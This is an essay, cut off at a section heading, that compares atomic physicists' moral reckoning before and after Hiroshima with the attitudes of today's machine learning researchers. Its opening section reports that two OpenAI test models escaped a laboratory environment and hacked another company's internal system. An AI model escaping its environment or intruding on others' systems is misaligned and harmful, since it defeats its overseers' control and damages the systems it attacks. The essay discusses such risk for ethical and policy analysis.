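# Moral reckoning before and after catastrophe: atomic physicists and machine learning researchers

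## What a moral reckoning is, and why the atomic bomb is the comparison

According to the biographer Jennet Conant, American radio stations began broadcasting a message from President Truman at eleven in the morning on 6 August 1945, announcing that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The reports came without warning for people in Britain on 7 August, according to an article in The Conversation on the British press. A physicist who had helped to build the bomb and opened a newspaper that day already knew that the weapon existed and that it worked. The news for the physicist was that it had been used on a city and that the public now knew about it.

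A machine learning researcher in 2026 has read alarming news, but no report of a destroyed city. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company's internal system, CNN reported. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about slowing development, according to Fortune (2026). In September, the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon drew wide attention, according to *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026).

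Many accounts of the physicists divide the story at the bombing. Bunk's *Activists and Stewards In the Shadow of Hiroshima*, for example, describes scientists becoming key political voices after it. If professions in general need a catastrophe before they face what they are doing, the lack of a great change among AI researchers is to be expected, whether or not their work is dangerous. But that lack needs some other explanation if professions can face what they are doing beforehand.

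### Belief, ownership and conduct

In a moral reckoning, the members of a profession face the harm that their work causes or may cause. A reckoning has three parts. Belief is judging that the harm is real or likely, ownership is accepting a share of the responsibility for it, and conduct is changing what one does. A reckoning in advance takes place before the harm has happened.

A person can easily have some parts of a moral reckoning without the others. Suppose an engineer trains models that imitate human voices and feels sure that swindlers will use them to rob pensioners, but regards this as entirely the swindlers' doing. The engineer has belief without ownership. Suppose a colleague also expects the robberies, thinks that whoever built the model shares the blame, and sleeps badly over it. If the colleague still ships the next version on schedule, belief and ownership have not led to a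 change in conduct.

Real cases are messier, but they show the same gaps, and ownership evidently does not match the size of a person's contribution. Paul Tibbets, who piloted the aircraft over Hiroshima, saw the result and said afterwards that the morality of the bombing "was not my business". The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Veterans on the Bombing of Hiroshima*, a set of interview excerpts, includes his remark and the recollection of Mary Lowe Michel, a typist at one of the project's plants. She cried in her room while people danced in the streets, because she had taken part in her "very small way".

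A moral reckoning does not match the facts very closely either. The Allies were holding ten German physicists who had failed to build a bomb at Farm Hall, an English manor house, when news of Hiroshima came. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how they came up with the flattering explanation that they had deliberately held back to keep Hitler from winning. Otto Hahn, one of the prisoners and a discoverer of nuclear fission, took the news especially hard and later campaigned against the military misuse of nuclear energy, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*.

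Observers of people who work on AI most often report a gap between what those people believe and what they do. Nielsen (2023), in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, describes meeting a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they worked there, the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen calls this an unusually stark version of a conversation he has had several times. A single anecdote from a party cannot show how common the attitude is, but it does show that at least one person holds this belief and works on AI anyway. People who do not build AI can have a similar gap. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, admits to having worried about superintelligent AI since 2015 without making any important life choice differently.

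Someone can think seriously about a harm, accept a share in it, and still conclude that the work was right, so unchanged conduct does not prove a lack of thought. The physicist Val Fitch favoured the use of the bomb at the time and still did in an interview decades later, chiefly because it spared the soldiers who were training to invade Japan. In the same interview, he wanted every effort made to put the genie back in the bottle. Others may want to stop but find that they cannot do so alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the leaders of the AI industry increasingly agree that a slowdown may become necessary, but no single laboratory can risk slowing down by itself. Comfort, considered judgement and competition can each keep people from acting on their beliefs, and each calls for a quite different response.

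A few researchers describe feeling something like a reckoning in advance. Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies how deep learning works, took worries about the eventual social effects of that research to the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The director suggested looking to the life of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Cooper read three biographies and, according to the Scientific American essay *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, was certain afterward only of not wanting to end life with a burden like Oppenheimer's. An early-career researcher in machine ethics wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute about leaving the 2023 film about Oppenheimer with much the same fear. Both are contemplating responsibility for something that has not happened and may never.

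### The two communities

The physicists' story, in outline, runs as follows in the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*:

- December 1938: the German radiochemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei.
- 2 August 1939: Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, writes to President Roosevelt that nuclear chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs.
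- 19 January 1942: Roosevelt approves production of an atomic bomb.
- 2 December 1942: Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
- 16 July 1945: scientists from Los Alamos explode a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert, the Trinity test, ten weeks after Germany's surrender.
- 6 and 9 August 1945: the United States bombs Hiroshima and then Nagasaki; Japan surrenders five days later.

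Each bomb killed and wounded tens of thousands of people, according to the National Park Service. The Manhattan Project, which produced them, was a secret government programme with 130,000 workers at its peak, and it had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy. Only a small fraction of those workers were physicists. The secrecy complicates any comparison, because none of them could raise doubts in public before August 1945. Norman Brown, a chemist at Los Alamos, remembered being distressed that the bomb had been used but also relieved, partly because people on the project now felt freer to talk.

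Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programmers write a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit a body of examples, instead of writing out the rules for a task themselves. Nobody can simply tell from the parameters what the finished model will do, so developers have to test it. The largest models can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, which is why people call them general-purpose AI. Frontier AI companies train the most capable of these models; the usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Machine learning researchers are a much larger group than the staff of these companies, just as most physicists in 1945 had never worked at Los Alamos.

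*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the feared harms into three categories. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways nobody can correct. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include damage to the labour market and to people's ability to make their own decisions. Criminals already use AI for scams, for blackmail and to make sexual images of people without their consent, but the more serious harms remain uncertain. Bengio and colleagues say governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

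### Why people reach for the bomb

Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things. The nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. Much of its use is political. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025, and people who want international controls treat nuclear treaties and inspectors as a model. Gibbons thinks parts of the analogy mislead policymakers.

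The moral comparison is narrower and concerns how people behave when they think their own work could be catastrophic. Some AI researchers apply it to themselves. In *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI*, Gardels recounts the film director Christopher Nolan's report of meeting AI scientists who speak of having an "Oppenheimer moment". Tallarita searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the physicists' reasons to carry on, and found several that AI developers also give, including that the discovery was inevitable and that an enemy would otherwise get there first. The bomb is also a practical choice for comparison because its makers left letters, memoirs and hundreds of interviews, which, as Nielsen points out, make it possible to follow how particular people's moral thinking changed over the years. Few other technologies have such a record, or such a clear division between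 before and after catastrophe.

The bomb and frontier AI differ greatly. The bomb was a weapon built by a wartime state project, and governments decided whether to use it. Frontier AI is a general-purpose tool that comes mostly from companies competing for customers, and the heads of those companies decide when to release it to the public. Gibbons adds that the harm from such a tool occurs when other people use it maliciously, which makes responsibility easier to disclaim than it was for someone who had assembled a bomb.

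### From a test to a disaster

"Before the disaster" can refer to several stages, because physicists did not go from pure theory to Hiroshima in one step. One stage is a demonstrated capability, which is proof that a technology can do something dangerous, without anyone being harmed. Trinity is the standard example. Byers (2002) notes that physicists had little doubt in 1944 that the bomb would work, so the test confirmed what they already believed. It also offered what *Scientists and the Bomb*, a history by the campaign group Global Zero, calls the first real glimpse of what a single bomb could destroy. Fallout from Trinity drifted over people living in New Mexico, so the example does not fit the definition perfectly. It belongs in this category because the bomb's builders learned about its power from the test, not about its victims.

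In a near miss, a serious failure occurs but little or no harm follows. On 26 September 1983, a computer error caused the Soviet warning system to report an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) describes that night as the closest the world has come to armageddon. The escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026 also looks like a near miss, though it was much smaller and ended in a real intrusion.

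A visible disaster is a sudden, large harm that the public can see and can trace to a particular technology. Hiroshima fits this definition fully, but Trinity meets almost none of it because the public did not know that the project existed. Because the harm must be sudden and traceable, a technology could do as much damage over twenty years, in small amounts and mixed with other causes, without ever producing a visible disaster.

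Writers on AI policy also speak of warning shots, which The Option Space describes as events serious enough to draw attention to future risks but short of global catastrophe. The term refers to an event's effect on people's expectations while there is still time to act, so events in the other categories can also be warning shots. A near miss can be one if enough people hear of it. Hiroshima was a visible disaster for the people in the city and also a warning shot for everyone who feared a general nuclear war.

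### The disaster-first claim

The disaster-first claim is that professional communities change course only after a visible disaster. The strong form allows no exceptions, so one clear case of a profession that changed course without a disaster would refute it. The weak form is that professions mostly change after disasters, which a single counterexample would not refute. Testing the weak form requires a fair count of cases, including professions that changed quietly and so left no famous event for historians to notice.

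Both forms of the disaster-first claim are about conduct. Evidence that scientists worried or felt guilty long before anything happened counts against the idea that belief and ownership require a disaster, but the disaster-first claim could still be true. Neither form implies that AI will follow the pattern. To argue that it will, we would also need a reason to think that AI resembles the earlier cases in whatever made the disaster necessary.

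People who discuss AI often fail to distinguish these claims, or to distinguish professions from governments. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) carefully state the weak form for international rules, which they say "rarely emerge through foresight alone". Their examples include the nuclear safety agreements that followed the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. They suggest that rapid progress on AI, too, may become possible only once the consequences of inaction become too severe to accept. But cases chosen because a crisis came first cannot show how often rules arise without one. Wilkinson and colleagues also say that experts had understood the nuclear and financial risks long beforehand but met political resistance, which suggests that a profession can hold the right belief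 for years while governments wait.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further in an interview with NDTV. He argued that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would jolt world leaders into acting on AI safety, and reported that the head of one AI company had privately called such a disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. His argument applies the strong form directly to AI, and it is again about governments.

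The claim also does not imply that a disaster would be enough. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, considers even the Chatham House view of Wilkinson and colleagues too optimistic, and fears that rivalry between companies and between the United States and China would prevent a common response to an AI catastrophe. One could accept both his view and the strong form, and conclude that change requires a disaster but might not follow one. One could also accept the weak form and still want action before a disaster. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency now. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to come first, but they do not call one desirable and want treaties drafted before it arrives.

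The physicists fit the claim less clearly than the usual telling suggests. Posner writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the Manhattan Project's scientists had deep concerns almost from the outset but lacked the power to impose limits. According to Byers, by 1944 many of them had begun to fear a post-war arms race more than a German bomb. The Atomic Heritage Foundation records that a petition with 155 signatures from the project failed to reach Truman in the summer of 1945. These fears and the petition look like belief, and some ownership, well before 6 August.

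## What physicists did before and after Hiroshima

Physicists began to act on such fears in 1939, before anyone had built a reactor or a bomb. Over the next six years, some of them tried to keep discoveries secret, lobbied Roosevelt and Churchill, wrote a report and signed a petition, and one gave up his post. Some physicists therefore had moral concerns well before Hiroshima, contrary to the usual story that these concerns began with the news of the bombing. That story is more accurate about what physicists did, because most of these early efforts involved few people and none changed how the United States used the bomb.

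### Keeping fission secret, 1939–1940

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those two could break up two more nuclei, and so on, doubling each time. Nobody knew of an element that behaved like this, but Szilard feared the consequences if somebody found one. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, he took out a patent and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries show dangerous results only to one another. He expected colleagues to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", and they did. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money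 from the patent and considered secrecy alien to science.

News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939 and made the danger much less remote. He took his worry to Fermi, then at Columbia University, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would happen and taking precautions.

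On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission, that a chain reaction might make extremely dangerous bombs possible and that a request for secrecy might follow. By mid-March the Columbia group had found that fission does release neutrons, probably about two each time, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia the same week. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, urged Fermi not to publish. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's decision and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers.

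Joliot's team had meanwhile reported that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. Szilard and his friends thought the number should still be kept secret. On 31 March one of them, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr also went along, though he doubted that anyone could make a bomb this way or that anyone could keep the secret. Joliot replied in early April that his opinion was "to publish now". On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

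Joliot had serious reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, was the idea of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A mistaken American press report had convinced his team that the main result was already public. They also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they were right about the only kind they had considered, which would use tons of natural uranium.

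Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives reasons for doubt. Only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before fission was discovered, but three more thought of it independently within about a week of the news. A pact could bind only the people who joined it, and German and Soviet physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves. Even if the plan had succeeded, it would probably have gained some time but not much more.

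The second attempt at secrecy went better. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, showed that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium would be enough for a bomb, as Nagamiya (2026) describes in *The Atomic Bomb*. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactor design, and that spring he persuaded a graduate student to hold back a finished thesis. He then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but the senior physicist at Columbia, George Pegram, took Szilard's side. The measurement mattered because a reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. German physicists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

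That June, after two physicists at Berkeley had published a step toward making plutonium, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee vet all papers on fission. Within weeks the committee was censoring fission research across the United States. The government had no part in this. Szilard had asked for official help in April, but an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they felt the need.

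Physicists clearly gave up one of their profession's strongest norms before anyone had built the weapon they feared. But their aim was to keep the bomb from Hitler, and most of those involved went on to help build one. The war also had a good deal to do with the timing. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, and he changed his mind while the German army was overrunning France.

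### Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr learned of the Allied bomb project only after he escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. He worried more about what would come after the war than about the war itself. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of 3 July 1944, in which he argued that the new weapon would completely change warfare and that, unless nations agreed in time to control it, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He also thought that if the wartime allies consulted one another before any question of using the bomb arose, the need to ward off a common threat might build trust between them on other matters too.

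He acknowledged that control would be difficult. In a second memorandum, of 24 March 1945, he wrote that it would take universal access to scientific information, with every major industrial and military enterprise open to international inspection. A standing committee of experts would have to update the rules as the technology changed.

Bohr had better access to power than any other scientist worried about the bomb. He reported on the project directly to the prime minister in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (May 1944), and Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice, raised the matter with Roosevelt. That September, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb in order to bring it under international control. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they wrote that "the utmost secrecy" should continue, that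 they might perhaps use the bomb against Japan after mature consideration, and that Bohr's activities should be investigated. A few days later Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, discussed Bohr with General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. Bush reported in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that neither of them saw much danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

Niels Bohr, one of the most respected physicists of his time, predicted the arms race and proposed a way to avoid it, but Roosevelt and Churchill turned him down, so a lack of foresight among scientists does not explain the arms race. No one knows whether Stalin would have responded to an early approach. It is also unclear what Roosevelt and Churchill gave up by refusing, since Soviet spies were already penetrating the project with what Ord calls dramatic success.

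### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, was one of the few people at Los Alamos with whom Bohr talked about an arms race. Rotblat had joined the project so that Hitler would not be alone in having a bomb. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This felt like a betrayal to Rotblat because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

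Before Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, security officers confronted him with a dossier that portrayed him as a Soviet spy. He showed that it was worthless, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, so any colleagues his real reasons might have persuaded did not hear them.

Historians have complicated this account. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat's superiors partly pushed him out. French scientists on the project wanted to visit Joliot, by then a known Communist, in liberated Paris. The resulting quarrel gave James Chadwick, the head of the British team, a reason to remove members who were not British, and Rotblat had declined to change his nationality. Rotblat warned readers that he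 had left out personal elements that were not unimportant. The dates also suggest that the news about Germany influenced him more than Groves's remark, since he stayed for about eight months after hearing the remark.

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima, but the larger change in his conduct came afterwards. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) describes his return to nuclear physics in Liverpool. Brown considers the real circumstances of his departure no less noble than the published ones. Chadwick wanted him in Liverpool partly to collate the data that British scientists were bringing back from the project. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat also taught students who he knew would work on Britain's own atomic programme. He resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medical physics only after the bombing of Japan, in a year when he also learned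 that his wife had died in the war.

### The Franck Report and the scientific panel's reply

The most developed argument against a surprise attack came from the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, where Fermi's group had built the first reactor. By 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, had already concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). When the Chicago staff heard of this, the Nobel laureate James Franck gathered a committee of seven that included Szilard. Eugene Rabinowitch, a chemist, wrote most of the committee's report, which was finished on 11 June.

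*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) begins by stating that scientists had once been able to disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but could no longer do so because the danger was too great. The argument that follows has five premises.

1. The United States cannot keep its lead for more than a few years. Scientists elsewhere know the basic facts, and no country can corner the world's uranium.
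2. Having more and bigger bombs will not make the country safe. An enemy who fears being outgunned has all the more reason to strike first, and American industry and population are crowded into a few cities.
3. The only effective protection is therefore an international agreement with real inspection, unless the country is prepared to disperse its cities and industries.
4. Every great power has reason to want such an agreement. What stands in the way is a lack of trust.
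5. A nation that secretly prepares an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly releases it will find it very hard to persuade others that it wants the weapon abolished.

They concluded that the United States should first show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, and offer to renounce it if others did the same. If Japan then rejected an ultimatum, the United States could still use the bomb against Japan, provided that the United Nations and the American public approved.

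Franck and colleagues also argued that early use would be an even worse idea if no agreement was possible. The arms race would begin in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration", and the United States would do better to delay the start while it built up a stockpile. On this assumption, even a harmless demonstration might be a mistake. They therefore advised against an attack without warning, whether or not control was likely.

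The Franck Report's argument depends very little on sympathy for the people of Japanese cities. It says its pessimistic case holds "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", presumably because it was written for officials at war. Some of its forecasts were good. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. It also doubted that the first bombs would be enough to break Japan's will or ability to resist. Japan surrendered five days after the second one, though the timing alone does not show how much the bombs contributed.

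A panel of four scientists who advised the Interim Committee replied on 16 June: Arthur Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) acknowledged that scientists disagreed about how to use the weapon. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others stressed the American lives that immediate use would save. The panel sided with the second group because it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. But it recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand.

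The two groups were largely answering different questions. The panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. Franck's committee had proposed one chiefly to make an international agreement possible, and would have accepted a longer war for that purpose. The panel noted that some people feared surprise use would wreck the prospects for international control and that others expected use to improve them, but it never examined the argument that surprise use would do such damage.

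Franck's committee and the panel both disclaimed any special authority on politics, but they drew different conclusions from this. The committee believed it had a duty to speak anyway, because it knew about a danger that the rest of the world had not heard of. The panel wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in the matter and no special competence to solve the problems it raised.

### The Chicago poll and Szilard's petition

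In July, Compton had the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, poll the Chicago scientists. According to Ptak (2008), Daniels asked about 250 of them, and 150 answered. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) listed five courses of action, which the table paraphrases.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a quick surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
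| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

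The second option is ambiguous because Daniels did not define "a military demonstration in Japan". The promise of another chance to surrender before "full use" suggests something short of destroying a city. But the third option is an *experimental* demonstration on American soil, which makes a military one in Japan sound like an attack on a real target. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* uses the phrase "military demonstration" for the combat use that Oppenheimer's panel favoured. Depending on the reading, either 61 per cent voted for striking Japan straight away in some form, or 83 per cent voted for some kind of demonstration in place of immediate full use.

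The sample has weaknesses too. Section chiefs showed the questions to "some of the members" of their groups, all the respondents voted in one afternoon, and Daniels left out two parts of the laboratory. On any reading of the results, only 19 of the 150 wanted no military use, and only 23 picked the option whose wording included no warning or second chance to surrender.

Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition that same month. His first version, dated 3 July and reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago. Hoping for more, he softened it, and on 17 July he and 69 others signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They argued that fear of a German bomb had justified the work and that Germany's defeat had removed that fear. They said atomic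 attacks on Japan could not be justified unless the United States first published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, refused to surrender. Even then, they wrote, the president should weigh the moral responsibilities, because the first nation to use the bomb might bear responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation".

The seventy signers equalled more than a quarter of the 250 or so scientists in the Chicago poll, although the two groups do not match exactly. They were only about one in 1,900 of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 130,000, but most of those workers were nowhere near a decision about the bomb, and many did not know what they were making. The larger figure of 155 signatures includes people at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. Szilard had sent copies there and to Los Alamos with a cover letter dated 4 July. In it he pointed out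 that people were blaming ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and that scientists who kept quiet about the bomb would have less excuse.

Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing, according to the introduction to the museum's *Szilard Petition*. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition's final text, found two later lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often record when their employment ended. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate against the signers.

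### Why the early reckoning stayed small

Groves wanted each person on the project to know only his or her own job, but Oppenheimer and others won considerable openness inside Los Alamos, according to Truthout's *thoughts on making the bomb*. Yet the Franck Report and the petition came from Chicago, which suggests that compartmentalisation was not the main obstacle to dissent. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) attributes Chicago's dissent to its scientists having finished their main task, which gave them time and distance for second thoughts while work on the weapon itself continued elsewhere.

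Rotblat recalled asking colleagues why they had stayed after the German threat was gone. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Project physicists did calculate whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but that was a question about the device and fitted into their work more easily than the question of what governments would do with it.

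Until late 1944, fear of a German bomb was a good reason to hurry and not to question the project. Franck and colleagues called it the main motive of the scientists who had pressed for the work. The organisation created out of that fear continued after the fear had gone, and people found other reasons to stay. Some accepted that using the bomb to end the war with Japan quickly would save American lives, and planned to help prevent its further use once peace came. Others told Rotblat that the project should have stopped but that saying so would hurt their careers.

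Rotblat thought that all these people were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide. The Chicago poll seems to conflict with this, since 85 per cent of voters did not choose the option of using the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. But Rotblat was recalling Los Alamos forty years later, and voting in a secret ballot is much easier than giving up a job. His account and the poll could both be accurate, because they describe different places and different degrees of concern.

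The physicists had themselves introduced secrecy to the field in 1940, for what seemed excellent reasons. By 1945 it had made each of the other obstacles worse. The scientists could not appeal to the public, could barely appeal to other laboratories, and learned of decisions only after officials had made them. Roosevelt and Churchill took Bohr's interest in openness as a sign that he might leak secrets.

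To a newspaper reader in the autumn of 1945, the physicists' doubts would have seemed to begin with Hiroshima, because the evidence of earlier doubts was still unpublished. The public did not see a version of the Franck Report until 1946, or the poll results until 1948, and Rotblat did not publish his reasons until 1985. The Army's censors also inked out parts of the Franck Report. They removed a sentence following the explanation that American scientists had feared a German bomb, and where the report had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket, they changed "million" to "thousand".

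### The scientists' movement after August 1945

Within weeks of the bomb becoming public, scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge formed local associations. Before the end of 1945 they joined these into a national body, soon called the Federation of American Scientists. That December the Chicago group published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch co-founded. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes the movement's members as mostly former Manhattan Project workers. In Britain, Rotblat helped set up an Atomic Scientists Association and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and bad uses of nuclear energy.

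Their first campaign was over who would run atomic energy in the United States. The War Department backed a bill, introduced in October 1945, that would have given military officers a large role and imposed severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists who had never lobbied anyone went to Washington to oppose it. The bill failed, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. Alice Kimball Smith describes the campaign in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965), the standard history of the movement.

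There was no progress toward international control, the aim Bohr and Franck had cared about most. In a 1950 letter to the United Nations, Bohr described the negotiations there as sterile and the world's scientists as split into camps.

This is the best evidence for the view that the reckoning followed the catastrophe, since nothing before August 1945 compares with it in scale. But within little more than a week, the bomb killed tens of thousands of people, the government revealed the project, and the war ended. The bombing certainly moved some people whom argument had not. Others could now say in public what they had been saying in secret, and the men who had told Rotblat that they would act once peace was restored could now do so. Much of the programme also predated the bombing. The *Bulletin* argued for international control in terms very like those of the Franck Report, and the same man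 worked on both.

### The hydrogen bomb report of October 1949

After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, several of the same people had to consider a second weapon before it existed. The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so the explosion has no natural size limit. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, a group chaired by Oppenheimer that included Fermi, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one.

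The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb project a better than even chance of success within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed it. The same report recommends producing more material for atomic bombs and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. The members objected to the hydrogen bomb in particular because it would have hundreds of times the explosive power of existing bombs and could devastate hundreds of square miles. No military target was large enough for it, so using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. They also worried about what the radioactivity from even a few explosions might do to the whole world.

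Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to give up the Super unconditionally. They argued that developing it would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate answer if the Soviets built one. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other nations to make the same pledge. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

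In June 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan and claimed no special competence in such matters. In 1949 both opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. Hiroshima may well have contributed to this change, but so could other differences between the two decisions. By 1949 the country was no longer at war, the new weapon was far larger, and its designers did not yet know how to make it work.

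Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, told Truman that three of the five commissioners, himself included, opposed going ahead. Gordon Dean, one of the other two, replied that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have no good effect on the Kremlin. Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and build the bomb if that failed. He and the advisers disagreed mainly about whether American restraint would influence anyone else, and none of them had much evidence.

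Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He called the country's defence "part of my responsibility as Commander in Chief of the Armed Forces" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb*, 2014). The advisers had asked the government to release enough information for a public statement of policy against the weapon. Their report stayed secret until the 1970s, when the physicist Herbert York reviewed it in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and concluded that their advice had been basically correct.

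## What a catastrophe adds to an argument

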